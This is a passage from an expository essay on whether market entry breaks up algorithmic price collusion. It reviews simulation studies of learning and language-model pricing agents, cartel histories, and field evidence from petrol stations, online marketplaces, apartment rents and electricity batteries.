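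Collusion can also survive because a new entrant would end it. Suppose four sellers can collude but a fifth would break up the collusion, roughly as happened with the deep Q-networks of Dawid and colleagues. If the fifth seller expected an equal share of the collusive profit, it would pay up to 480,000 to enter. If it foresees the collapse, it expects at most 240,000 from a week of undercutting and nothing afterwards, so it stays out if entry costs more than that. The four incumbents can then keep charging 4. They don't have to commit to a price war to deter entry, because collusion would collapse with five sellers anyway.

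If better software allowed five or more sellers to collude, this protection would disappear and new sellers would enter. In the example, they would keep entering until there were ten sellers, all charging 4. A growing number of sellers therefore does not prove that they are competing, and an authority would also have to check whether prices fall as new sellers enter.

Stiglitz describes a similar effect among potential entrants. A firm that could profitably replace the incumbent may stay out if it expects another firm to replace it before it has recovered its costs. Having many potential entrants can therefore make each one less willing to enter.

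Incumbents may even prefer that collusion would end if a third firm entered, because the prospect of competition delays entry. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues find that in some cases two incumbents earn more by competing from the start than by colluding and then admitting a third firm. This can happen in their main model, where firms choose quantities, because the third firm may enter later under competition. Until it enters, the two competing firms each earn 44% of the monopoly profit, compared with 33% for each of three colluding firms. In the logit market, the ranking is reversed: two competing sellers each earn 223 per 1,000 potential buyers, while three colluding sellers each earn 250.

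*When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2017) finds that the possibility of entry may make collusion easier when firms can go bankrupt in a price war. This is probably because driving out rivals is worth less if new ones can replace them. Without entry, and under some other conditions, patient firms start a price war immediately and fight until at most one is left.

A lack of entrants doesn't prove that barriers are high. The most likely entrant is often a firm that already sells something similar nearby, and *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* shows that firms can collude by staying out of each other's markets. In its model, firms can always sustain this collusion if competition between two firms in the same market would be intense.

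### Entry and the breakdown of real cartels

Studies of explicit cartels suggest that entry is a more common problem than the theory's emphasis on undercutting implies. Levenstein and Suslow examined case studies of 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries. Entry was the main cause of disruption in just over a third of the episodes, while disputes over how to share the market or adjust the agreement ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth. The count may understate the role of entry, because when a cartel invited a newcomer to join and then couldn't agree on its share, Levenstein and Suslow classified this as a bargaining problem.

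The ranking is less clear in samples of international cartels. In the four that Levenstein and Suslow compare, entry or competition from substitute products contributed to 15–41% of breakdowns, and cheating or disagreement contributed to 24–59%. These samples don't separate secret undercutting from open disputes, so they can't show which threat is greater. All the figures come from known cartels, which may differ from those that stayed hidden.

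The risk of entry probably rises over time, although the formula above holds λ constant. Levenstein and Suslow point out that the longer prices stay high, the more time outsiders have to respond. They cite Andrew Dick's study of American export cartels, in which a cartel in its tenth year was 28% to 48% more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth, though entry may not be the only reason.

In the nineteenth century, American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices, limit output and divide up territories, sometimes with help from state governments. Each arrangement collapsed within a year or two, which Levenstein attributes to insufficient entry barriers.

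British shipping cartels were better at keeping rivals out. Fiona Scott Morton studied 47 attempts to enter their routes. Some entrants joined the cartel peacefully. Others faced a price war, which typically lasted about three months and halved prices to the ports they served. The cartels tended to fight entrants with little money or experience and to admit stronger ones. This fits the theory's point about credibility, since a price war costs less to carry out against a firm that can't survive it for long. The cartels could also limit their price cuts to particular ports, which a seller with one public price can't do.

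However, frequent retaliation may be a sign that a cartel is unstable. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) studied international cartels and separated those that antitrust authorities ended from those that died naturally, through defection, disagreement or entry. Cartels that punished suspected cheating were more likely to die naturally, though the punishments may not have caused the instability. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand varied were less likely to break up.

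Explicit cartels can negotiate a newcomer's share, compensate members for lost sales and lobby together for protection. Sellers that collude only through their pricing software cannot do these things, so they depend more on existing barriers and on how their programs respond to a new seller.

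## How pricing algorithms respond to entrants

A pricing algorithm can learn how to respond to a new seller only by encountering new sellers, whereas the theory of entry assumes that incumbents already have a plan to fight the entrant, share the market with it or ignore it. Calvano and colleagues tested algorithms that trained alongside a rival that repeatedly entered and left the market, and algorithms that suddenly faced a rival they had never encountered.

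### A rival that comes and goes at random

In the first test, an outsider repeatedly entered and left the logit market, which alternated between one and two sellers in one version and between two and three in the other. In each round, the outsider had a 0.1% chance of entering or leaving in some runs and a 0.01% chance in others, so it stayed for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 rounds. At one round every two minutes, close to the fastest repricing rate on Amazon, that is about a day and a half or two weeks.

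The profit gain Δ fell below 60%, compared with 85% for two permanent sellers and 64% for three. The programs' strategies were best responses to each other in fewer than 10% of sessions, even at the prices they actually charged. Punishments were mild, and undercutting was often profitable. Calvano and colleagues say that this change hindered collusion more than any other they tried, although profits stayed far above the competitive level. They give one result for both versions, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 85% is due to turnover rather than to the third seller.

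The programs must have found it harder to learn, because weaker incentives can't explain the fall. Even in the runs with more turnover, there was only a 0.1% chance that the outsider would leave before the next round. This lowers the effective discount factor from 0.95 to 0.949, while two sellers in this market need only 0.39 to sustain collusion. Calvano and colleagues attribute the difficulty to uncertainty and the larger table of estimates, but in the version with one or two sellers, the table grows only from 3,375 cells to 3,600. A more likely problem in that version is that the sellers meet in only half of the rounds, so each has half as much experience of its rival.

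Random entry also differs from the entry that economists worry about. This outsider pays nothing to enter, high prices don't attract it, and a price war can't drive it away, so the programs have no reason to keep prices low to deter it.

If high prices attracted entry, the algorithms might have a reason to price below the monopoly level. In the logit market, two sellers each earn 337 per 1,000 potential buyers at the monopoly price and 304 at a price halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Suppose the halfway price attracts nobody, while the monopoly price brings in a permanent third seller with some probability in each round. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, the two sellers do better at the halfway price if that probability is above about 3%, even if all three would then collude. If entry would end collusion, a probability of 1% is enough. Calvano's experiment shows how turnover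 disrupts learning, but it does not show whether high prices attract entrants who then bring prices down.

### Trained programs with a new rival

In the second test, Calvano and colleagues gave each program a new partner after it had finished learning with its original one. They switched off random experiments, but the programs kept updating their estimates. Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%. If both sellers charge the same price, that means the price fell from about 1.77 to 1.53, only 4% above the competitive price. The collusive strategies the programs had learned worked almost exclusively with their original partners.

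The drop was temporary, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Their Δ was somewhat below 85%, but it reached the original level if the researchers let the algorithms experiment again. A tenth of a typical run is about 85,000 rounds, or four months at one round every two minutes. A new rival could therefore lower prices for a few months without permanently ending collusion.

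However, this test only replaces one seller, so the market still has two, both using experienced programs. A third seller would cause a more basic problem, because a table with rows for two sellers' prices has nowhere to record a third. The owner would have to redesign and retrain the program, unless it recorded only a summary such as the lowest rival price. Even if collusion survives a change of partner, it might not survive the entry of a third seller.

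### Language models as newcomers

A new seller could avoid most of this training by using a language model like those Fish and colleagues tested. But the seller would still have to make a profit while competing with the pricing software already in the market.

Bichler and colleagues had language-model agents compete against one other program in a winner-takes-all market. Over 2,000 rounds, an agent that revised its pricing every 25 rounds earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit against each of four standard learning programs. It did so mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. Markets with only these learning programs can take 100,000 to 10 million rounds to settle.

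The advantage largely disappeared when the rival could see the agent's price and had enough information about demand to calculate what every other price would have earned. One such rival program priced just below the agent and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. The agent stopped trying to keep the price high after about 200 rounds.

All these rivals started untrained, so the experiment doesn't show how a language model would perform against incumbents whose programs had already learned to collude. An incumbent with years of sales records is probably more like the well-informed program than the four beginners, which suggests that an entrant's advantage would be smaller in practice.

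An entrant that sets prices with a language model may also join the incumbent at a high price rather than bring the price down. In a single run, Bichler and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a simple rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without one. From the third round, the agent matched the rule's price exactly, and the two split the buyers. Each split counted as a sale for the rule, so both prices rose. By round 21 they had reached the highest price buyers would pay, and they stayed there.

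### Driving out weaker rivals

Incumbents may instead try to get rid of a rival through predatory pricing, which means giving up profit to drive it out and recovering the loss afterwards. Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025), in *Algorithmic Predation*, studied this with neural networks that learned prices by trial and error. Three firms compete for four rounds. A firm with demand D, price p and unit cost c sells D − p units, so it earns (p − c)(D − p). Its demand in the next round is

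next D = D + average price − own price

A seller with a low price therefore gains customers gradually instead of all at once. No firm can charge less than its unit cost. If a firm's D falls below that cost, the firm can no longer sell at a profit, so it leaves permanently and the others take over its customers.

All three firms started with D = 1. Two had a cost of 0.80, and the researchers varied the third firm's cost from 0.42 to 0.95. When the third firm had a very large cost advantage, it learned to drive out both rivals. With a smaller advantage, it drove out one and shared the market with the other. When costs were similar, all three firms stayed, and when the third firm's cost was much higher, the other two drove it out.

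This can happen without prices below cost. If the third firm's cost is 0.51 and it charges exactly that while its rivals charge 0.80, the average price is about 0.70, so each rival's D falls by almost 0.10 per round, to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.71. After three rounds both rivals have to leave, even though they never charged more than their own cost. The networks learned a less extreme strategy at this cost. The low-cost firm started with a price close to its cost, one rival was gone by the third round, and the two remaining firms then raised their prices.

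The low-cost firm later gained more than it had given up early on, and no firm in any of the markets could have raised its total profit by more than 0.032 by changing its strategy. Predation was therefore close to the best available strategy and not a learning error. Buyers sometimes benefited overall because the early price cuts outweighed the later increases.

The study shows that learning programs can drive rivals out of a market, but it doesn't test whether they can keep new ones out. Its model doesn't allow entry, so the surviving sellers can raise prices without attracting a competitor. The result also depends on sellers having unequal costs. Sellers of the same product who share a supplier would have costs close enough that none of them leaves, so the study gives little reason to expect predation among the equal sellers in most collusion experiments.

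*The Role of Information and Algorithms in Digital Markets* (Parekh, 2025) includes work with Arina Nikandrova that comes closer to real entry. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, played both an incumbent and the entrants that repeatedly threatened it. The incumbent chose how much to produce, and each entrant decided whether to enter. In some markets the incumbent learned to produce enough to make entry unprofitable, and in others it was aggressive, although it was not very good at maximising its profit. Parekh's abstract and introduction are inconsistent about which market conditions led to which behaviour, so it is hard to say whether the model excluded rivals only where theory predicts it. There was also only one incumbent, so it couldn't leave it to others to fight entrants, as a colluding seller might.

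### A second seller and an incumbent that learns

Prices may stay high even when a newcomer simply maximises its own profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) analyses a market where the first seller uses a no-regret algorithm. In the long run, such an algorithm earns at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. It therefore won't keep charging a high price that a rival regularly undercuts, which seems like a safeguard against collusion.

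A second seller then enters and looks for the most profitable way to price against this algorithm. The entrant earns more by varying its price at random, in a way that makes high prices worth trying for the incumbent, than by always undercutting slightly. If it always undercut, the incumbent would lower its price too.

Consider Werner's market of 60 buyers with finely divisible prices. Suppose the newcomer never charges less than 1.47, and the probability that its price is above any level p between 1.47 and the monopoly price of 4 is 1.47/p. An incumbent that charges p then earns

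60 × p × 1.47/p = 88

on average, whatever p is. Since every price in this range earns the same, a tiny change in the newcomer's probabilities is enough to make a price just under 4 the incumbent's best choice. The incumbent settles there and wins the 37% of rounds in which the newcomer charges 4. The newcomer wins the other 63% at lower prices and also earns 88 on average. Buyers pay an average of 2.94, about 74% of the monopoly price.

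The newcomer draws its prices from the same distribution whatever the incumbent does, so it isn't threatening the incumbent and the high price is not collusion. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay high for any no-regret incumbent and any newcomer that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. They can guarantee only a small share of the monopoly price, but their numerical results support the 74% in the example. They prove similar results for a logit market.

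Entry lowers the price from 4 under monopoly to 2.94, which helps buyers, but much less than the competitive price would. This result depends on the newcomer adapting to the incumbent. If both sellers instead use a common type of no-regret algorithm that chooses whichever price has earned the most on average, prices in the winner-takes-all market become competitive. The result also covers only one incumbent, so it doesn't show what happens when a newcomer meets several sellers that already collude.

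### Sellers that do not follow the algorithms

In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) study larger groups, with N sellers competing in a winner-takes-all market without costs. At first, all the sellers use programs whose strategies form an equilibrium, possibly at the monopoly price. Then one seller starts setting prices by hand, which the researchers model as a no-regret strategy, while the other sellers' programs continue as before.

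Ten sellers in the market of 60 buyers together earn at most 240 per round, so an equal share is 24. The seller that switches can't earn more than 24 afterwards, because otherwise switching would have been profitable from the start and the strategies would not have been an equilibrium. But a no-regret seller earns at least as much as it would have by charging any fixed price. If all its rivals charged more than 1 in over 40% of rounds, a fixed price of 1 would earn it more than 24. Its rivals can therefore all charge more than 1 in at most 40% of rounds and, by the same reasoning, more than 2 in at most 20%. Adding up these limits over all prices gives a maximum average price of 1.32.

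In general, the limit is (1 + ln N)/N of the highest price buyers will pay:

| Sellers | Highest average price, as a share of the monopoly price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 20% |

These figures apply if the seller that switches is the least profitable one, or if all sellers earn the same. For any other seller in the less profitable half, the limit falls with N in the same way but may be higher by a constant factor. If the most profitable seller switches, prices can stay close to the monopoly level. In this model, more sellers make collusion more fragile because each earns a smaller share of the profit, so prices must be lower to keep a seller that switches from earning more than its old share.

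One such seller may not be enough to lower the price if the other programs adapt to it. Collina and colleagues show that programs that take its behaviour into account can keep the price near the monopoly level with any number of sellers. These programs no longer have to limit that seller to its old profit.

If M sellers use no-regret strategies, however, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1) of the monopoly price. This limit is 74% for two sellers, 41% for three, 20% for four, 9% for five and 4% for six. It holds whatever the other sellers do and however many there are, because the M sellers compete with each other. Sellers that adapt to their rivals can therefore keep the price high when they face one no-regret seller, but not when they face five.

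These are long-run averages for identical goods, and prices could be higher while the independent sellers are still learning. Real people may also cooperate more readily than the model assumes. In Werner's experiment, many people who faced a program learned to cooperate with it.

The sellers who switch in this model were already in the market, whereas an entrant adds to the number of sellers and has no previous profit to compare. Part of the argument still applies to entrants, though. Suppose incumbents want to hold a no-regret newcomer to 5% of the monopoly profit so that it can't cover its costs. The average price can then be at most 0.05 × (1 + ln 20), or about 20% of the monopoly price, for as long as the newcomer stays. Incumbents therefore can't drive out such a seller while keeping prices high. They would need either a price war or a way to compete for only the newcomer's customers.

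### Price cuts aimed at an entrant's customers

In 2021 the CMA warned that, in theory, incumbents could use personalised pricing algorithms to find the customers who are most likely to switch or are crucial to a new competitor, and cut prices only for them. This would make predatory pricing cheaper and more effective.

In the previous section's market of 60,000 buyers, the incumbents did better to lose 4,000 a week to a small newcomer than to lose 60,000 by cutting their price from 4 to 3 for everyone. If they can offer the lower price only to the 1,000 buyers the newcomer would have won, the cut costs them just 1,000, which is less than they would lose by ignoring the newcomer.

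The software doesn't have to be very accurate. Each discount costs 1, so incumbents save money if they can reach all 1,000 buyers with fewer than 4,000 discounts. Other buyers still pay 4, and the newcomer may sell nothing. If incumbents could target discounts this way, their reluctance to match small entrants would no longer protect those entrants.

Targeted discounts can also undermine collusion between the incumbents, who would have to agree on who pays for them and could use them to undercut each other secretly. Dorner adds that personalised pricing makes collusion more complicated because it replaces one common price with many. Targeted discounts therefore seem more dangerous when a single dominant seller uses them than when several colluding sellers do.

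### Data, software and the cost of entering

Algorithms can also make entry harder. Dorner points out that few firms can build the best AI systems and that machine learning benefits greatly from more data. Where better pricing is a strong advantage, an incumbent may gain customers and use the extra data to improve its pricing further. On online marketplaces, the CMA says, established sellers may be able to manipulate the ranking algorithm so that fewer shoppers see a new seller just when it needs to grow. Having to learn how a platform's algorithm works, and adapt each time it changes, can also be a barrier to entry.

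On the other hand, the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) lists lower barriers to entry among the benefits of automated pricing, because automation reduces costs and human error. It also describes language models as powerful, low-cost tools that more businesses can now use to set prices. For very cheap products, a model that sets every price may still cost too much to run, but the agent that Bichler and colleagues tested reduced this cost by revising its pricing only once every 25 rounds.

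Buying software from a vendor only partly solves a new seller's problem. Dorner argues that data brokers and outside developers may just shift concentration from sellers to their suppliers. If a few vendors serve the whole market, a new seller can enter cheaply but may get its prices from the same program as the incumbents. The number of sellers then rises more than the number of independent decision-makers.

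The CMA's 2026 article does not measure how pricing software affects entry, and the CMA's 2021 warning about targeted price cuts is theoretical. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar markets before and after incumbents adopt pricing software, looking at how many sellers enter, how long they survive and how far prices fall after they arrive.

Until there is such evidence, the case that algorithms lower entry barriers seems strongest where newcomers mainly lacked pricing skill. That is plausible for a small retailer with thousands of products, but less so where the main obstacles are advertising costs, reviews or a licence, because cheaper pricing tools do little to reduce these. Incumbents can also buy the same tools and use them to respond faster. Language models may have narrowed the gap in pricing skill between large and small sellers, but they don't give a newcomer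 the incumbents' sales records. In Bichler's experiment, knowledge of demand and of the rival's price removed the language model's advantage.

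## Evidence from real markets

In real markets, researchers have to compare places or products that already have different numbers of sellers, because they can't add a seller and leave everything else unchanged as they could in a simulation. They also often have to guess which sellers use pricing software.

### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They found that adopting the software raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, but only if the station had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

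Stations don't disclose whether they use such software, so the researchers inferred it from their prices (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They tracked how often each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test. Some may have met it by coincidence or because a new manager took over, but most of the changes came in summer 2017, when vendors' promotional material suggests the tools became widely available.

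Stations that adopted the software may also differ from those that did not. For example, a skilled manager may be more likely to buy the software and would have raised the margin anyway. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters may help stations pay for the software. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%. The estimate could still be too high if the brands that promoted the software also made other changes to their pricing policies at the same time.

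In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all the stations adopted, relative to markets where none did. (The 28% that Bichler and colleagues quote for two-station markets comes from an earlier draft.)

Pricing software can raise margins without affecting competition, for example by predicting demand better or following wholesale prices more closely. These improvements should also help a station with no competitors. Since margins didn't rise in local monopolies, the increase elsewhere probably came from a change in how stations compete. The comparison is imperfect because good forecasts may be worth more to a station that can lose customers to a nearby rival.

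The 40% figure combines markets with two and three stations, so it doesn't show how much a third station weakens the effect. But if margins rise only when every station adopts a pricing algorithm, a rise is less likely in markets with more stations. If each station independently had a 20% chance of adopting, both stations would adopt in 4% of two-station markets, and all five would in 0.03% of five-station markets. Even with an 80% chance, all ten stations would adopt in only 11% of ten-station markets. Stations of the same brand tend to adopt together, so the likelihood probably falls less steeply in real markets.

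Clark and Ershov also looked at how prices changed in markets where all stations adopted pricing algorithms. A station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This could be either punishment or ordinary competition.

In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. They must have learned in fewer rounds than Calvano's Q-learning programs, which took about 850,000. A station would have to change its price every 37 seconds to fit that many rounds into a year. Vendors say their programs train on past data first, which could shorten the learning period after adoption.

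Another possibility is that neighbouring stations used the same program. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they could not observe which program each station used. Bramante argues more broadly that unless researchers know which algorithms firms use, they can't be sure they are measuring the effect of machine intelligence at all.

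German petrol stations are also well placed to collude. They sell nearly identical products and have had to report every price change in real time since 2013, so competitors can see a price cut at once. A new competitor needs a site, tanks and permits, so the effect may be weaker in markets that are easier to enter.

### Competing for one prominent offer

Online marketplaces are easier to enter, and many sellers often offer the same product. The marketplace displays one offer most prominently, in the "Buy Box". Sellers compete for this position much as they would in a winner-takes-all market.

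In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Wieting and Sapi analysed more than two months of prices for about 2,800 popular products on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. They found that sellers using algorithms could raise or lower the Buy Box price. According to the seminar abstract in Cerna's *Algorithms in the marketplace*, prices were particularly high when two algorithms competed and the product had a medium number of sellers.

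This pattern differs from the steady decline that theory predicts as sellers are added. One explanation is that software makes the most difference when the number of sellers is intermediate, because a few sellers can keep prices high without it and many sellers can't even with it. That would fit the CMA's view that algorithms matter most in markets already close to collusion. But causation may also run the other way, because products with high prices attract more sellers.

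On Amazon, repricing software seems to have increased competition at first. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that sellers who started using it cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by almost 10%. Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to try to get competitors to raise theirs.

Suppose two poster sellers use pricing programs that undercut each other by 10 cents until the price reaches the cost of €4. One program then raises its price back to €10. The other still undercuts by 10 cents, so it charges €9.90, and the descent starts again. Over the cycle, both sellers earn more than they would by staying at €4.

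With three sellers following these rules, one reset isn't enough, because the two sellers still at €4 each see a competitor at that price and stay there. All but one of the sellers would have to reset at about the same time, which is harder to arrange with more sellers.

Musolff found that resetting did work in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, where competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. It may have worked with more than two sellers because several of them reset at the same quiet hour. The result suggests that software can raise prices with more sellers than the two or three in the German markets, though it doesn't establish six as a general limit.

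A fall of 9.67% followed by a rise of 11.4% would bring the price almost exactly back to where it started. The two estimates may not apply to the same products, but they show that the effect of software depends on whether prices are compared with those before any automation or with those during the price war that automation caused. Musolff's model predicts that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price, and that cycles could become much more common. So far cycles are rare, even among products with at least one seller that uses a repricing tool.

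### Many landlords and two software vendors

Apartment rents provide evidence from a market with many more competitors. In the United States, the 50 largest property managers together run only about 23% of the apartments in buildings with five or more units. But until 2017, most of those that used pricing software bought it from either RealPage, which sold YieldStar, or its competitor Rainmaker, which sold Lease Rent Options (LRO).

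In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They collected adoption data by hand from conference surveys, press releases and social media, so they didn't have to infer adoption from prices. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software, including those of the 20 largest managers.

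Part of the software's effect was to make rents respond faster to the market. During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without it. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they had higher rents and more empty apartments. This supports RealPage's argument that its software improves forecasts.

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods where different shares of buildings used the same software. If the software only improved forecasts, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings adopted it. If it maximised the users' joint profit, more adoption should raise rents and lower occupancy, because a tenant put off by one building's rent would be more likely to find the others expensive too. They found higher rents and lower occupancy where more buildings used the software.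 A common increase in costs could produce the same pattern, so they also estimated how tenants choose between apartments, then calculated the rents that would maximise each landlord's own profit and those that would maximise the joint profit of landlords using the same software. The joint-profit model fitted the data better for both software vendors.

The difference between the two models averages $25 per apartment per month. Calder-Wang and Kim put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for the 4.2 million apartments they count is closer to $1.3 billion. An article published by PYMNTS argues that the effect is small because apartment buildings are nearly full. If one building raises its rent, the others have little room for the tenants who leave, so the buildings already compete weakly and gain little by coordinating.

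They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of YieldStar and users of LRO, even though collusion was strongest between two programs in most of the simulations. But the two vendors also faced competition from the three quarters of buildings that didn't use such software. Shared software seems to have reduced the number of independent decision-makers without leading those that remained to collude.

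In December 2017, RealPage bought LRO, which left one company supplying more than 95% of adopters. If the number of vendors matters, rents should have risen most where RealPage and LRO had similar shares. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant change in rents or occupancy in the following year. However, RealPage kept the two programs and their databases separate, so there were still two programs under one owner.

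Calder-Wang and Kim don't know how the software calculates rents, and they call prices "coordinated" if they fit joint profit maximisation, whether or not anyone intended to coordinate. It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from sharing information, which can change prices even when every landlord acts independently. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a method to separate the effect of information sharing from that of coordination (*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, 2026).

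### How large a vendor's share has to be

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) examined the same question in the Australian electricity market. Large batteries charge when power is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, often in the evening after solar output falls. Software usually calculates their bids, which can change every five minutes. Two systems, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known.

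Eschenbaum recalculated the market price as if a battery had sold some of the power it was holding back, allowing for the value of keeping that power for later. Suppose the sale would earn the battery's owner $500 but lower the market price enough to cost other owners using the same software $800. An owner maximising its own profit would sell, but software maximising its clients' joint profit would not.

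In cases like this, batteries held back power in the evening peak in a way that gave the interests of their software provider's other clients almost as much weight as those of their own owners. Eschenbaum then replaced those clients' batteries in the analysis with 500 different groups of similar batteries that used other software, and none of the groups explained the behaviour as well. The batteries were therefore probably not just responding to market conditions that affected them all.

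The effect appeared only where a provider controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity with bids close enough to the market price to affect it. Below that share, the test could have detected joint behaviour but found none. Above about 70%, a single owner usually held most of the provider's capacity, so the test couldn't separate the effect of shared software from that of shared ownership.

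The provider's clients near the market price typically included two or three separate owners, and a count based on ownership would treat them as independent competitors. Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at $5.5 million a year, which is modest, but the number of batteries is growing quickly. The 30% threshold comes from one market and two providers, so it may not apply elsewhere. It fits the earlier four-seller example, in which a vendor with two clients raised prices only a little.

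As in that example, the behaviour isn't collusion as defined here. Regulators should measure how much of a market each software provider controls, as well as how many firms compete in it.

### High prices from faster reactions

Prices can also rise when firms neither collude nor share software. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2021) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

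Brown and MacKay argue that a slow retailer has less reason to cut its price because it knows a fast competitor will respond before the cut attracts many customers. The fast retailer can then charge more too while staying slightly cheaper. Brown and MacKay estimate that these differences in technology raised average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%.

The logit market used earlier shows how this depends on the number of sellers. Suppose one seller always responds immediately with its most profitable price, the others know this and set their prices first, and no seller threatens to punish another.

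| Sellers | Competitive price | Slow sellers' price | Fast seller's price | Profit gain Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.64 | 1.54 | 38% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1% |

With two sellers, speed alone produces over a third of the profit available from full collusion. With four, the effect almost disappears, because a slow seller that cuts its price takes most of its new buyers from other slow sellers, who can't respond. So a field study that finds software raises prices less in markets with more sellers doesn't prove that the software was colluding.

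The German results don't fit the case of a single fast firm, because margins didn't rise when only some stations adopted pricing algorithms. But Brown and MacKay also show that if all firms use rules that respond to competitors' prices, even simple rules can support prices as high as under full collusion, without strategies designed to punish price cuts. They therefore say the German effect could come from either collusion or this kind of mutual commitment.

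Faster reactions can even make collusion less likely. In the two-seller example, the fast seller earns 294 per 1,000 potential buyers without colluding, compared with 223 in ordinary competition and 337 under full collusion. If collusion broke down, the fast seller would lose only 43 per round instead of 114, so the threat of a price war would be a weaker deterrent.

In a later version of their paper, Brown and MacKay add that simple pricing algorithms can make mergers raise prices more than they otherwise would. In that case, the number of firms would matter more with algorithms than without them.

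Brown and MacKay's *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025) models a market in which one firm has a faster pricing algorithm and commits to it for several periods. That firm can push prices up by itself, even if its rival cares only about immediate profit and so couldn't sustain collusion. Consumers can end up worse off than under full collusion. The model shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. In Gelman's *What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more expensive* (2026), MacKay named online retailers and petrol stations as possible examples but said the research hadn't examined which companies do this.

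### Who competes with whom, and who enters

To count competitors, researchers have to decide which firms compete with each other. The 2021 draft of the German study treated each ZIP code as a market. Two stations facing each other across a ZIP code boundary would count as two monopolies, while three stations in separate villages might count as competitors. If a third of the supposed monopolies had a competitor nearby, and software raised margins by 15% at those stations, the monopoly group would show an increase of about 5%. There was no measurable effect in that group, which suggests that this error was not large.

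Boundaries are harder to draw in rental markets. Calder-Wang and Kim's data cover about 37,000 buildings in 666 areas, or 56 per area on average, but a tenant looking for a cheap apartment won't consider most of the expensive ones. In the Australian electricity market, the price can be affected by a different group of batteries every five minutes.

Markets with few sellers also differ from others in ways that affect prices. A village may have only one petrol station because it has too few drivers for two. Researchers can remove the effect of lasting differences like this by comparing each market before and after firms adopt software. This shows what software does in a village with one station and in a town with three, but not what would happen if two more stations opened in the village.

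The most direct evidence would come from new sellers entering markets where incumbents already use pricing software, but such cases are hard to study. Petrol stations and apartment buildings take a long time to build. Sellers join online marketplaces every day, but researchers can't see which firms considered entering and decided against it.

*Algorithmic Assortment Curation* examines how the number of sellers, prices and quality changed when an online marketplace introduced a Buy Box. More sellers then offered each product, and buyers got lower prices and better quality where competition for the Buy Box was intense, but the marketplace as a whole became more concentrated. The algorithm chose which offer to display and didn't set prices, so the study can't show whether entry breaks up algorithmic collusion. Because the number of sellers per product and marketplace concentration can rise together,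 competition could appear to increase by one measure and decrease by the other.
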